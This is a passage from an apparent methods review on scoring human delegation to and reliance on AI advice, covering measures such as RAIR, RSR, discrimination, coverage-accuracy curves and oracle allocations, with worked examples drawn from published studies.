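Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to better choices, not just more delegation to a stronger AI. The results partly support this, since the group with both kinds of information delegated only about 0.7 more of the 12 items than the group with neither. People in a pilot test were right 57% of the time, so even if a perfect AI had taken over that many extra items at random, accuracy would have risen by only about 2.4 percentage points.

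But information about incomes may also have helped people classify the profiles they kept, which would raise team accuracy without any better delegation. The study recorded a solo answer for every item, so the two effects can be separated by comparing team accuracy with random delegation, as in the 100-item example. That comparison holds the person's own skill and delegation rate fixed.

People often delegate to save work, but this design leaves that reason out because participants had to classify every profile anyway. The results show how people delegate when they care about accuracy, and may not carry over to an office where delegating lets people finish earlier.

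### How many items are enough

Twelve items per person is not many. If the AI were right three-quarters of the time and its errors were unrelated to people's, someone with a solo accuracy of 57% would have only five or six disputed items. For a true rate p and n disputed items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 60% and n = 5, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. If everyone had a 60% chance of giving each disputed item to the better party, about 8% of people would still score 100% by luck, and about 9% would score 20% or less. Differences in individual rankings would therefore be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 96 disputed items, or 320 items in total if 30% are disputed, as in the running example. Scores that use only one kind of disputed item would need even more items in total.

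Most studies can therefore estimate how well a group delegates, but not how well each member does. The simplest method is to pool all the disputed items. With 200 people and 5 items each, treating the choices as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points for a 60% rate, which is too small because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. The 10,560 answers in the study by Fogliato and colleagues came from only eight people, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling participants instead of individual answers.

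Pooling also gives more weight to people who disagree with the AI more often. Suppose one person chooses well on 8 of 10 disputed items and another on 0 of 2. The pooled rate is 67%, while the average of their two rates is 40%. The pooled rate describes a typical disputed item, and the average describes a typical person. But in a per-person average, a rate based on two items counts as much as one based on ten, and anyone with no disputed items drops out.

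Whether a study gives equal weight to each observation or to each participant can affect its conclusions. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. The estimate was 0.49 percentage points with equal weight for each observation and 0.50 with equal weight for each radiologist, but the p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.054, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

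A multilevel model estimates the group's average and the differences between people at the same time. It can also allow for some items being harder than others, which matters when everyone sees the same few items. It moves estimates for people with little data towards the group average. If true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 60%, someone who chose well on all 5 disputed items would get an estimate of about 67%, not 100%. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used a related method to keep random error from exaggerating the differences between radiologists. A multilevel model is probably the best choice for most delegation studies, though with very few people its estimate of how much they differ will be rough.

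Using the same solo answers to measure both a person's ability and their benefit from the AI creates a bias that no statistical model can fix. Someone who does badly on the unaided items by chance will look less able and will also seem to gain more from help. When Yu and colleagues made this error on purpose, radiologists with larger solo errors appeared to benefit much more. With separate cases for the two measures, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

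Before collecting data, researchers should register the main score and what it will be compared with, such as random delegation or the AI alone. They should also decide how to weight people and items, and how to handle dropouts and participants with no disputed items. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, registered two groups of chest conditions for their main analysis and used the others as a check. Simulating the study beforehand with invented participants takes little effort and can show whether the planned number of disputed items is enough to detect a difference that matters.

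## Scoring how people use advice: relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

If a study records each person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer for every item, researchers can count how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and kept their own when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues turned these counts into two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) for switching and relative self-reliance (RSR) for keeping one's own answer. The scores are informative mainly when read together, because someone who accepts all advice gets a perfect RAIR and someone who ignores it all gets a perfect RSR.

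### From eight combinations to two scores

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how many of the 100 items would be in each combination if the person in the running example had first answered alone, then seen the AI's advice and given the same final answers as before. It also shows how each combination is labeled under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ignores the first answer.

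| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Items | For RAIR and RSR | Traditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Not counted | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Incorrect self-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
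| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Incorrect AI reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Not counted | Over-reliance |

RAIR covers the items where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share on which the person switched to the AI's answer. RSR covers the items where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share on which the person held firm:

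RAIR = 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%

RSR = 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%.

The same arithmetic works for delegation. The person who delegated handed over 12 of the 20 items that only the AI would get right (60%) and kept 7 of the 10 that only they would get right (70%). These figures reflect a different skill from using advice, though, because a delegator chooses without seeing the AI's answer.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, because one can't tell from these cases whether the AI had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes agreement for the same reason in a study where 46 people used an AI to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart. People occasionally abandon an answer that the AI also gave, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this reflects reliance.

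Leaving these cases out changes how many errors are attributed to the advice. Under the traditional view, the person in the example over-relied on 13 of the AI's 20 errors, or 65%, including 10 they would have made anyway. But the advice led them to abandon a correct answer on only 3 of the 10 items where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, a failure rate of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, since misleading a doctor who had the right diagnosis is worse than failing to correct one who had the wrong one.

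Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use the traditional view, ten use this one, and two use a third. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. In such a study, an interface that simply discouraged people from using the AI would look like an improvement.

### From the two scores to team accuracy

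If people keep their first answer whenever the AI agrees with it, the two scores determine the team's result. The team gets the 60 items that both parties get right, plus the disputed items on which the person ended with the better answer:

team correct = 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR = 60 + 12 + 7 = 79.

RAIR counts twice as much as RSR here because there are twice as many items that only the AI gets right as items that only the person initially gets right. Raising RAIR by 10 percentage points adds two correct answers, while raising RSR by 10 points adds one.

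With RSR at 70%, the person beats the AI's score of 80 if 60 + 20 × RAIR + 7 > 80, which requires a RAIR above 65%. They would have to switch to the AI's answer on at least 14 of the 20 items, two more than they did.

Schemmer and colleagues give a general version of this condition. Write CA for the number of items where the person is first wrong and the AI right, and IA for the number where the person is first right and the AI wrong. The team beats the AI if

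RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA.

This is the rule that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones, restated in terms of the two scores. Schemmer and colleagues present this as the condition for complementary performance, but it compares the team only with the AI. A person who is better than the AI and ignores all its advice meets the condition without gaining anything. To beat the person's solo result as well, the team also needs

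RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA.

In the example, the team meets this second condition easily (12 against 3) but narrowly fails the first (7 against 8).

### The chance line

Suppose someone switches on 40% of disputed items with no idea which advice is right. They will on average switch on 40% of the items where the AI is right, for a RAIR of 40%, and on 40% of those where it is wrong, for an RSR of 60%. Whatever their switching rate, someone who switches at random will have an average of

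RAIR + RSR = 1.

On a graph with one score on each axis, this is a straight line from "never switches" to "always switches". How far someone's scores rise above it measures discrimination, their ability to tell good advice from bad:

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 1.

The result equals the rate of switching to correct advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. In the example it is 0.60 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.30. A perfect judge of advice would score 1, and someone persuaded more easily by wrong advice than by correct advice would score below 0. On tasks with more than two options, people can also switch to a third answer, so someone who changes answers at random may also score below 0.

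People can easily mistake a high RSR for good judgement. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed public data on 223 dermatology professionals, whose average RSR was 85.1% but whose average RAIR was only 10.0%. They kept their first answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which gives a discrimination of −0.05. For 244 people judging art, the average RSR was 66.6% and the average RAIR was 30.6%, which gives −0.03. These slightly negative values may be noise, since only 5 of each person's 24 items came with wrong advice, but neither group showed any sign of recognising wrong advice.

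People did somewhat better in the ten datasets analysed in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which cover more than 41,000 decisions. When the AI contradicted them, people switched to correct advice 34% of the time and kept their own answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, for a discrimination of 0.14. Correct advice contradicted them on about 21% of items and wrong advice on about 13%. At those rates, people reject correct advice on about 14 items in every 100 and correct the AI on about 10, so the team's accuracy is three or four percentage points below the AI's.

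A simple difference between switching rates has one drawback, which is that people who rarely switch cannot score highly. Someone who accepts 10% of correct advice and 2% of wrong advice scores only 0.08, although they are five times as likely to accept the correct kind. Berger and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. In terms of the two scores, it is

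d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The person who rarely switches has a d′ of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 of the person in the running example. The method assumes that people's impressions of correct and wrong advice follow normal curves with equal spread, which a handful of disputed items per person cannot test.

Separating ability from willingness shows why the team in the example fell short of the AI. If the person had the same d′ but was more willing to switch, accepting 85% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, the team would score 60 + 17 + 4 = 81 and beat the AI, even though RSR would fall from 70% to 40%. Berger and colleagues conclude that people in their datasets could not distinguish good advice from bad well enough and also took too little advice overall from AI systems that were right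 77% of the time.

### What explanations changed in the hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues applied the two scores to their hotel-review experiment, in which half the participants saw the words that had influenced the AI. After excluding one person, they had data from 199 people, who each judged 16 reviews. The AI model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose equal numbers of reviews that it classified correctly and incorrectly, so its accuracy in the study was 50%. This produced many disagreements in which the AI was right and many in which the participant was right. It also made the AI slightly less accurate than the participants, who were right about 55% of the time on their own. The participants did not know how accurate the AI was.

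| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Schemmer and colleagues did not calculate discrimination. The last row follows from their two averages.

They took the high RSR without explanations as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the discrimination score suggests otherwise. These participants kept their first answer 72% of the time when only they were right, and 70% of the time when only the AI was right. They may have stuck with it partly because giving a first answer had anchored them.

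Schemmer and colleagues also concluded that explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. The rise in RAIR was at the edge of significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). They argued that RSR would also have fallen significantly if people had simply become more willing to switch to the AI's advice.

The experiment was too small to support that argument. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the change in RSR, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. That range includes a fall of 9 points, which would cancel the gain in RAIR. Discrimination rose by about 0.07, with a standard error of roughly 0.06 if errors in the two scores are unrelated. The true standard error may be smaller, because people who switch a lot raise RAIR and lower RSR, but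 the rise could still be noise.

Final accuracy supports their conclusion better. Seeing the advice lowered participants' accuracy by 1.56 points without explanations and raised it by 2.45 points with them, a significant difference (p = 0.02). People who are right 54% of the time would not be expected to improve by indiscriminately following an AI that is right 50% of the time, so some participants had probably become better at judging the advice. However, if participants and the AI disagreed on about half of the items, the changes in RAIR and RSR would explain only about half of this four-point difference. The explanations may have helped, but participants' discrimination with them was still only 0.08, barely above chance.

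Trust affected participants' willingness to follow the AI's advice more clearly than their judgement of when to follow it. In a statistical model of the same data, participants who trusted the AI more had higher RAIR and lower RSR. The two effects were about the same size, as one would expect if trust moved people along the chance line instead of above it.

### When one score rises and the other falls

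A later experiment shows that an explanation can look helpful on one score and harmful on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, with advice from an AI that was right on 7 of them. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw the image features that had influenced the AI, similar photographs from its training data, or a combination of the two. Discrimination in this table is again calculated from the two published scores.

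| Explanation | RAIR | RSR | Discrimination | Accuracy gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.30 | 7.2 points |
| Image features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 4.1 points |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 7.3 points |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.23 | 5.5 points |

Compared with no explanation, similar photographs raised RAIR by about 8 points and lowered RSR by more than 9. Casolin and colleagues say that explanations with examples improve people's reliance on the AI and worsen their self-reliance. A simpler reading is that the photographs made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Discrimination hardly changed, and neither did the accuracy people gained from the advice. The other differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, and no explanation clearly improved on showing the advice alone.

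The scores also depend on how researchers treat people who had no eligible items. Casolin and colleagues calculated RAIR and RSR for each person and then averaged each score across people, entering 50% for anyone whose first answers always matched the AI's. This puts such people on the chance line, although they had no opportunity to show whether they could judge the advice. Liu leaves the score blank, which seems sounder, but the average RAIR and the average RSR may then describe slightly different groups of people.

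Combining both kinds of success into one figure can completely hide a loss in one of them. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju report RAIR and RSR alongside accuracy on the items where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the running example, the person got 19 of those 30 items right (63%), while someone who accepted all the advice would get 20 right (67%). A person who catches most of the AI's errors can look worse on this measure than one who never checks.

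*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with real data. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of listings. The simplest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed one added separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

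The researchers' main score, which they call appropriate reliance, was the share of correct final decisions. It rose from 61.8% with the simplest display to 66.9% with the most detailed one. People followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Because the AI was usually right, the gain outweighed the loss:

0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 7.2 − 2.1 = 5.1 points.

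The same changes in behaviour would have lowered the score if the AI had been right on fewer than about 47% of listings. Mishra and colleagues separated the two effects and concluded that the extra detail made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

The researchers traced part of the effect to listings where the photograph and specification verdicts agreed. Showing participants this agreement raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen listings where it was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

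Mishra and colleagues did not record a first answer, so their two rates cover all items and are not RAIR and RSR. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives about 0.12 for the simplest display and 0.13 for the most detailed, but this does not isolate people's ability to judge advice. In the running example, the person ended with the right answer on 90% of the items the AI got right and 35% of those it got wrong, which gives 0.25. If they had ignored the AI, the rates would have been 75% and 50%, which also gives 0.25, so when the rates cover all items, a person's own skill at the task can look like skill at judging advice.

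### What the scores leave out

RAIR and RSR are usually based on different numbers of items. In the example, one more good decision raises RAIR by 5 points but RSR by 10, so RSR is the noisier score. An expert working with a weak AI may have dozens of chances to keep a correct answer against wrong advice and almost none to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. Experts and beginners are also hard to compare, because the items an expert first gets wrong are probably harder. Studies should therefore report the counts behind each percentage, which also let readers recalculate the team's accuracy.

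Both scores give every mistake the same weight, as a simple count of correct answers does. Where some mistakes matter more, researchers can calculate the scores separately, for example for malignant and benign cases, though this leaves fewer items for each calculation. The scores are also based on how each decision turned out, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* argues against defining appropriate reliance item by item.

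RAIR and RSR don't count right answers that neither the person nor the AI gave at first. Suppose the AI's wrong advice prompts the person to rethink, and they solve 3 of the 10 items that both initially got wrong. The team's score would rise from 79 to 82, enough to beat the AI, but RAIR and RSR would stay at 60% and 70%. Schemmer and colleagues accept that such cases matter for complementary performance but regard them as collaboration rather than reliance.

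Neither score counts cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers, which are more common when a task has many possible answers. For example, a patient may have dengue when the person says "cold" and the AI says "influenza". Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI makes scoring even harder, because its output often has no single correct version and people can edit it instead of accepting or rejecting it whole.

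## Comparing a person's choices with the best possible allocation

RAIR and RSR describe how someone handled two kinds of disputed item. To judge all of a person's choices together, researchers can compare them with an oracle allocation, which assigns each item to the person or the AI to get the best team result possible with a stated amount of knowledge. The usual version, a hindsight oracle, assumes full knowledge of who would be right on every item. It is easy to calculate if the person and the AI have each answered every item alone, but nobody could match it in practice, so a large gap between a person and this oracle may be weak evidence of poor judgement.

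### Allocation accuracy

Allocation accuracy is the share of disputed items that end up with the right party. In the 100-item example it is 19 out of 30, or 63%. A hindsight oracle would place all 30 correctly and score 60 + 30 = 90.

The oracle's lead over the better party equals the number of items that only the weaker party gets right. In this example, the AI is the better party with 80 correct answers, and the oracle adds the 10 items that only the person gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this lead on 3,957 items related to overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an agent's plan was safe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. It was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. The human answer alone was right on 12.7% of items and the AI alone on 15.5%, so a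 hindsight oracle would score 78.0%, 12.7 points above the AI.

Allocation accuracy can favour someone who delegates every item to the AI, which would score 67% here. The score for disputed items that He, Kuiper and Gadiraju report has the same problem. It is fairer to compare each person's score with the scores from other ways of delegating the same number of items.

### Building the curve

A coverage–accuracy curve shows team accuracy at every level of coverage, from the person keeping all the items to keeping none. The easiest way to build it is to start with nothing delegated and hand over one item at a time.

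The team scores 70 with nothing delegated and 80 with everything delegated. If the person picks items to delegate at random, each one adds a tenth of a correct answer on average, so the average score rises in a straight line from 70 to 80. Machine learning research uses the same baseline, for example in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026).

The hindsight oracle first delegates the 20 items that only the AI gets right. Each one adds a correct answer, so the score reaches 90 at a delegation rate of 20%. The oracle then delegates the 70 undisputed items, which don't change the score, so the curve stays flat until the delegation rate reaches 90%. Finally, it delegates the 10 items that only the person gets right. Each one loses a correct answer, so the curve falls to 80.

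The person's result is a single point on this graph, at a delegation rate of 50% and a score of 79. Random delegation would average 75 at that rate and the oracle would score 90, so the person is

(79 − 75) / (90 − 75) = 27%

of the way from random to oracle. Measured from the worst possible allocation, which scores 60, the same point is 63% of the way up. Studies that report a "share of the possible gain" should therefore state where they start counting.

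The oracle's score also depends on the delegation rate. Someone who delegates only 5 items can score 75 at most, however well they choose them. Comparing their score with the oracle's at the same rate measures how well they chose the items, while comparing it with the overall maximum of 90 also penalises them for delegating too little.

### A whole curve from confidence ratings

Each session shows the team's score at only one delegation rate, the one the person chose. If people also rate their confidence in each item before they see the AI's answer, researchers can work out the team's score at other rates. They hand items over to the AI one by one, starting with those the person was least confident about, and recalculate the score at each step.

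Suppose the person in the example used four ratings, and delegated the items they rated "guessing" or "unsure".

| Rating | Items | Person right alone | AI right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Unsure | 30 | 21 (70%) | 24 (80%) |
| Fairly sure | 25 | 18 (72%) | 20 (80%) |
| Certain | 25 | 21 (84%) | 20 (80%) |

Raising the cut-off one rating at a time gives five points on the curve. The straight lines between them show how the team would perform on average if the person chose at random among items with the same rating.

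| Ratings delegated | Delegation rate | Random | Person's ratings | Hindsight oracle | Person's accuracy on kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70% |
| Guessing | 20% | 72 | 76 | 90 | 75% |
| Guessing, unsure | 50% | 75 | 79 | 90 | 78% |
| All but certain | 75% | 77.5 | 81 | 90 | 84% |
| All | 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 | None kept |

The curve peaks at 81, one item more than the AI scores alone. This person's sense of their own ability was good enough for the team to beat the AI, but they stopped delegating too early. Their actual result of 79 could not show this, because it depends on both how well they ranked the items and how many they delegated.

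A lead of one item could easily be due to luck. The method also tends to make people look better than they are if researchers pick the best cut-off after seeing the results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, avoided this by setting their cut-offs on 40% of the items and reporting results for the other 60%.

Sorting by the person's own confidence works well here because the AI is right 80% of the time at every confidence rating. If the AI were also less accurate on the items the person finds hard, the least confident items would not be the best ones to hand over. The right order depends on the difference between the AI's and the person's chances of being correct. The suitability ratings that Spitzer and colleagues collected for both the person and the AI would make it possible to sort items by that difference.

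The area under the curve summarises all the cut-offs in one number. It equals the curve's average height, which is the team's expected accuracy if the delegation rate were drawn at random from 0% to 100%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the equivalent interpretation for curves that plot errors. In the example, the area is 78.0 for the person's ratings, 75 for random delegation and 87.5 for the hindsight oracle, so the ratings are 24% of the way from random delegation to the oracle.

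### Accuracy on kept items

These curves come from research on classifiers that can decline to answer, known as selective prediction. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the idea to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the risk–coverage curve, which plots a classifier's error rate, counting only the items it answers, against the share of items it answers.

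In a later line of research called learning to defer, a human expert answers the items the classifier declines. The expert's answers count, so the natural score is the accuracy of the whole team. Xu and colleagues cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples of this research. When a person delegates to an AI, the person plays the classifier's role and the AI plays the expert's.

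The two kinds of accuracy can give very different impressions. At a delegation rate of 50%, the person in the example is right on 78% of the items they kept, up from 70% on the full set. The AI would have got 80% of those items right, so the increase alone doesn't show that the person chose well. Accuracy on kept items can also reach 100% if someone keeps a single easy item, and it is undefined for someone who keeps nothing.

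Accuracy on kept items is useful when the main concern is which answers can go out unchecked. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that 7.3% of its model's answers were wrong, but only 2.6% were wrong among the four-fifths of answers with the highest confidence. A reviewer could use this to decide how many answers to check. Team accuracy is a better measure of delegation because it includes the results on items the person gave away.

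Accuracy on kept items can fall as a person or model hands over more items. This happened in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), where one model learned to hand over mostly images from the positive class, whether or not it classified them well. If a person's accuracy falls this way, they may be delegating a type of item rather than the items they find hard.

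### Problems with area scores

Traub and colleagues object to the most common area score, the area under the risk–coverage curve, because it gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If a classifier's most confident answer is wrong, its error rate is 100% when it answers only that item, at least 50% when it answers two, and so on. With 100 items, a mistake on the most confident answer adds about seven times as much to the area as a mistake on the fiftieth most confident.

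As a result, one classifier can be more accurate than another and better at ranking its answers, yet get a worse area score. Traub and colleagues found a case of this on a standard set of photographs. A few very confident mistakes caused it, many of them on photographs that were ambiguous or had the wrong reference label. The same could easily happen in a delegation study with doubtful reference answers.

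Their alternative divides the number of mistakes among the answered items by the total number of items instead of the number answered. A mistake ranked first then counts about twice as much as one ranked fiftieth. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, the new measure changed the top three on five of them. A team-accuracy curve also divides by all the items, so it avoids this problem.

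*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) points out that the size of the area also depends on how accurate the two parties are, so it is mainly useful for ranking methods on the same data. The person's score of 78.0 is better than random delegation to an AI that is right 80% of the time, but random delegation to an AI that is right 90% of the time would score 80. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) deals with this by reporting the improvement over random choice.

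The area also averages over delegation rates that nobody would use. If a hospital can send at most 20% of its scans to an AI, the results at 90% are irrelevant to it. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* therefore also reports areas for rates up to 20% and up to 40%, and *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* gives the combined accuracy at four rates chosen in advance. For a study of people, the most informative figure is probably their score at the rate they chose, shown next to the random and oracle scores at that rate. The area can then show whether a different cut-off would have helped.

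### Luck in the hindsight oracle

Suppose that a person and an AI both guess on every two-choice question, independently of each other. Each is right half the time, and both are wrong on a quarter of the questions. A hindsight oracle would therefore score

1 − ½ × ½ = 75%.

A rule for choosing between them in advance could average at most 50%, and the other 25 points come entirely from looking at the answers before choosing.

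*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) analyses this problem for systems that choose between language models. Someone who commits to one party in advance can expect, at best, the higher of the two parties' chances of success on that item. The hindsight score also depends on how often their successes coincide. For two guessers who are each right half the time, it ranges from 50% if they are always right on the same questions to 100% if they are never right on the same ones. The effect grows with the number of parties. Ten models that each have an independent 10% chance of success would have a hindsight score of 65%.

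The same reasoning applies to the running example. If the person had a 70% chance on every item and the AI had an 80% chance, with unrelated errors, the hindsight oracle would average

1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94%.

Delegating everything would still be the best strategy in that case, and it would average 80%. The example's oracle score of 90 is lower than the oracle score in that case, so it cannot show by itself that the person and the AI are good at different items. Researchers also need to find out whether the same party would tend to be right again.

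Repeated answers to the same question can be used to estimate how far a hindsight score exceeds the best possible choice made in advance. Chen used 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 language models. Assuming the answers were independent, the gap was 0.4 points on school mathematics, 3.5 points on competition mathematics and 5.1 points on graduate-level science. These models gave fairly stable answers, and the gap may be larger when people guess on two-choice questions.

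With too few repeats, luck still inflates the estimated accuracy of the best possible allocation. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers per question from each of 21 language models on 16 benchmarks. Picking the model with the best record on those ten answers for each question, and scoring it on the same answers, overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%. After correcting for this, an oracle that knew each model's true chance of success on each question would still make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model. Luck therefore explains only part of the apparent gain, at least when the choice is between language models.

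A simple safeguard is to choose the best allocation using one set of answers and score it using another. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for the related problem of choosing how many answers to sample from a model before taking a majority vote. Splitting the samples in half lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another. With the two guessers, this method would give an average of 50%, the correct ceiling.

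*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts an option as successful only if it is right in two independent attempts. The paper describes the result both as a conservative lower bound and as the most a selection rule can reach. It can't be the most a rule can reach when answers involve luck. Two guessers who are each right half the time would together score 44% on this test, but always choosing either one would score 50%.

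It is often impractical to collect a second set of answers from people. A study with only one answer per item should at least report the oracle score expected if the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, so that readers do not mistake a score of 90% for proof of complementary strengths.

### An oracle limited to what the person could know

A foresight oracle makes the best choice possible with the information available before the decision. To calculate its choices, researchers sort the items into groups that the person could tell apart, find whether the person or the AI is more accurate in each group, and assign the whole group to the more accurate one.

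If the person in the example has only their confidence ratings to go on, the best plan is to keep the items they are certain about and delegate the rest. This plan scores 81, the peak of the curve. The AI alone scores 80, the person actually scored 79, and a hindsight oracle would score 90. Of the 11 items between the person and the oracle, 9 could therefore not have been gained using the ratings alone.

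Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, make the same three-way comparison for language models. They prove that the gain available from any advance information is at least zero and at most the hindsight gain. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, where the hindsight oracle scored between 9.7 and 30.7 points above the best single model. The best rule that used only the question achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. They point out that one rule's failure does not prove that the questions contain no useful clues, since a better rule might use them. Similarly, a person's poor delegation does not prove that they had no useful clues.

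Results look similar when people are paired with AI. Xu and colleagues found that people were right on 49.9% of their test items and the AI on 68.9%. Only the people were right on 8.9%, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 77.8%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence scored 69.3%, which achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain over the AI alone, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence signal and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better of the person and the AI alone.

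A person's ability to tell situations apart matters more than how often they and the AI disagree. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who treats all situations that look the same to them as one category and delegates the whole category if they expect the AI to do better there. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a hidden driveway can't take it into account when deciding whether to hand over the wheel or take it back. Finer categories raise the foresight oracle's score, which would equal the hindsight score if every item had its own category.

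Researchers therefore need to choose the categories before they see the results and make each category large enough to estimate each party's accuracy. If they divide 100 items into 80 groups, luck will decide which party does better in most groups. They should also base the categories on features people could plausibly notice, such as a blurred image or an unfamiliar subject.

The categories can also affect which AI is worth using. Greenwood and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent whose users never trust it with business trips. Its designer could make it more useful by training it only for personal travel, even if this lowered its accuracy across all trips. Ranking AI systems by their solo accuracy could therefore place the more useful agent lower.

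### Grading outcomes or strategies

The choice between the two oracles reflects a disagreement about what "appropriate" reliance means. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, where following the AI is appropriate if it turns out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, where following the AI is appropriate if one would expect it to do better than the person.

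They object to outcome grading for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether a choice was appropriate until the result is known, so a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and was unlucky would be judged to have chosen badly. Second, it can grade identical choices differently. If two loan applications contain the same information and the AI recommends approving both, a lender who accepts both recommendations may be graded "right" about the borrower who repays and "wrong" about the one who defaults.

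Another of their examples shows that good outcome-graded reliance doesn't guarantee a good team. On an image task with 1,000 possible labels, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but both people can always tell when it is right. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet Avery's team scores 82% and Blake's 55%.

Strategy grading requires deciding what information the expectation should use. Fok and Weld list options including the two parties' past accuracy, the details of the item, the AI's recommendation and its explanation. Using past accuracy alone can never produce complementary performance, because it always favours the same party. Complementary performance is possible when the choice also depends on the details of the item, as when a photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Someone who delegates without seeing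 the AI's answer can use only past accuracy and the details of the item.

In the running example, whether the person chose well depends on what they knew. If they knew only the two overall accuracies, they should have delegated everything, so they were wrong to keep 50 items. If they also knew how accurate they were at each confidence rating, they made the right choice on 75 items and were wrong only to keep the 25 they were fairly sure about, which left the team with 2 fewer correct answers. Under outcome grading, they made the wrong choice on 11 of the 30 disputed items.

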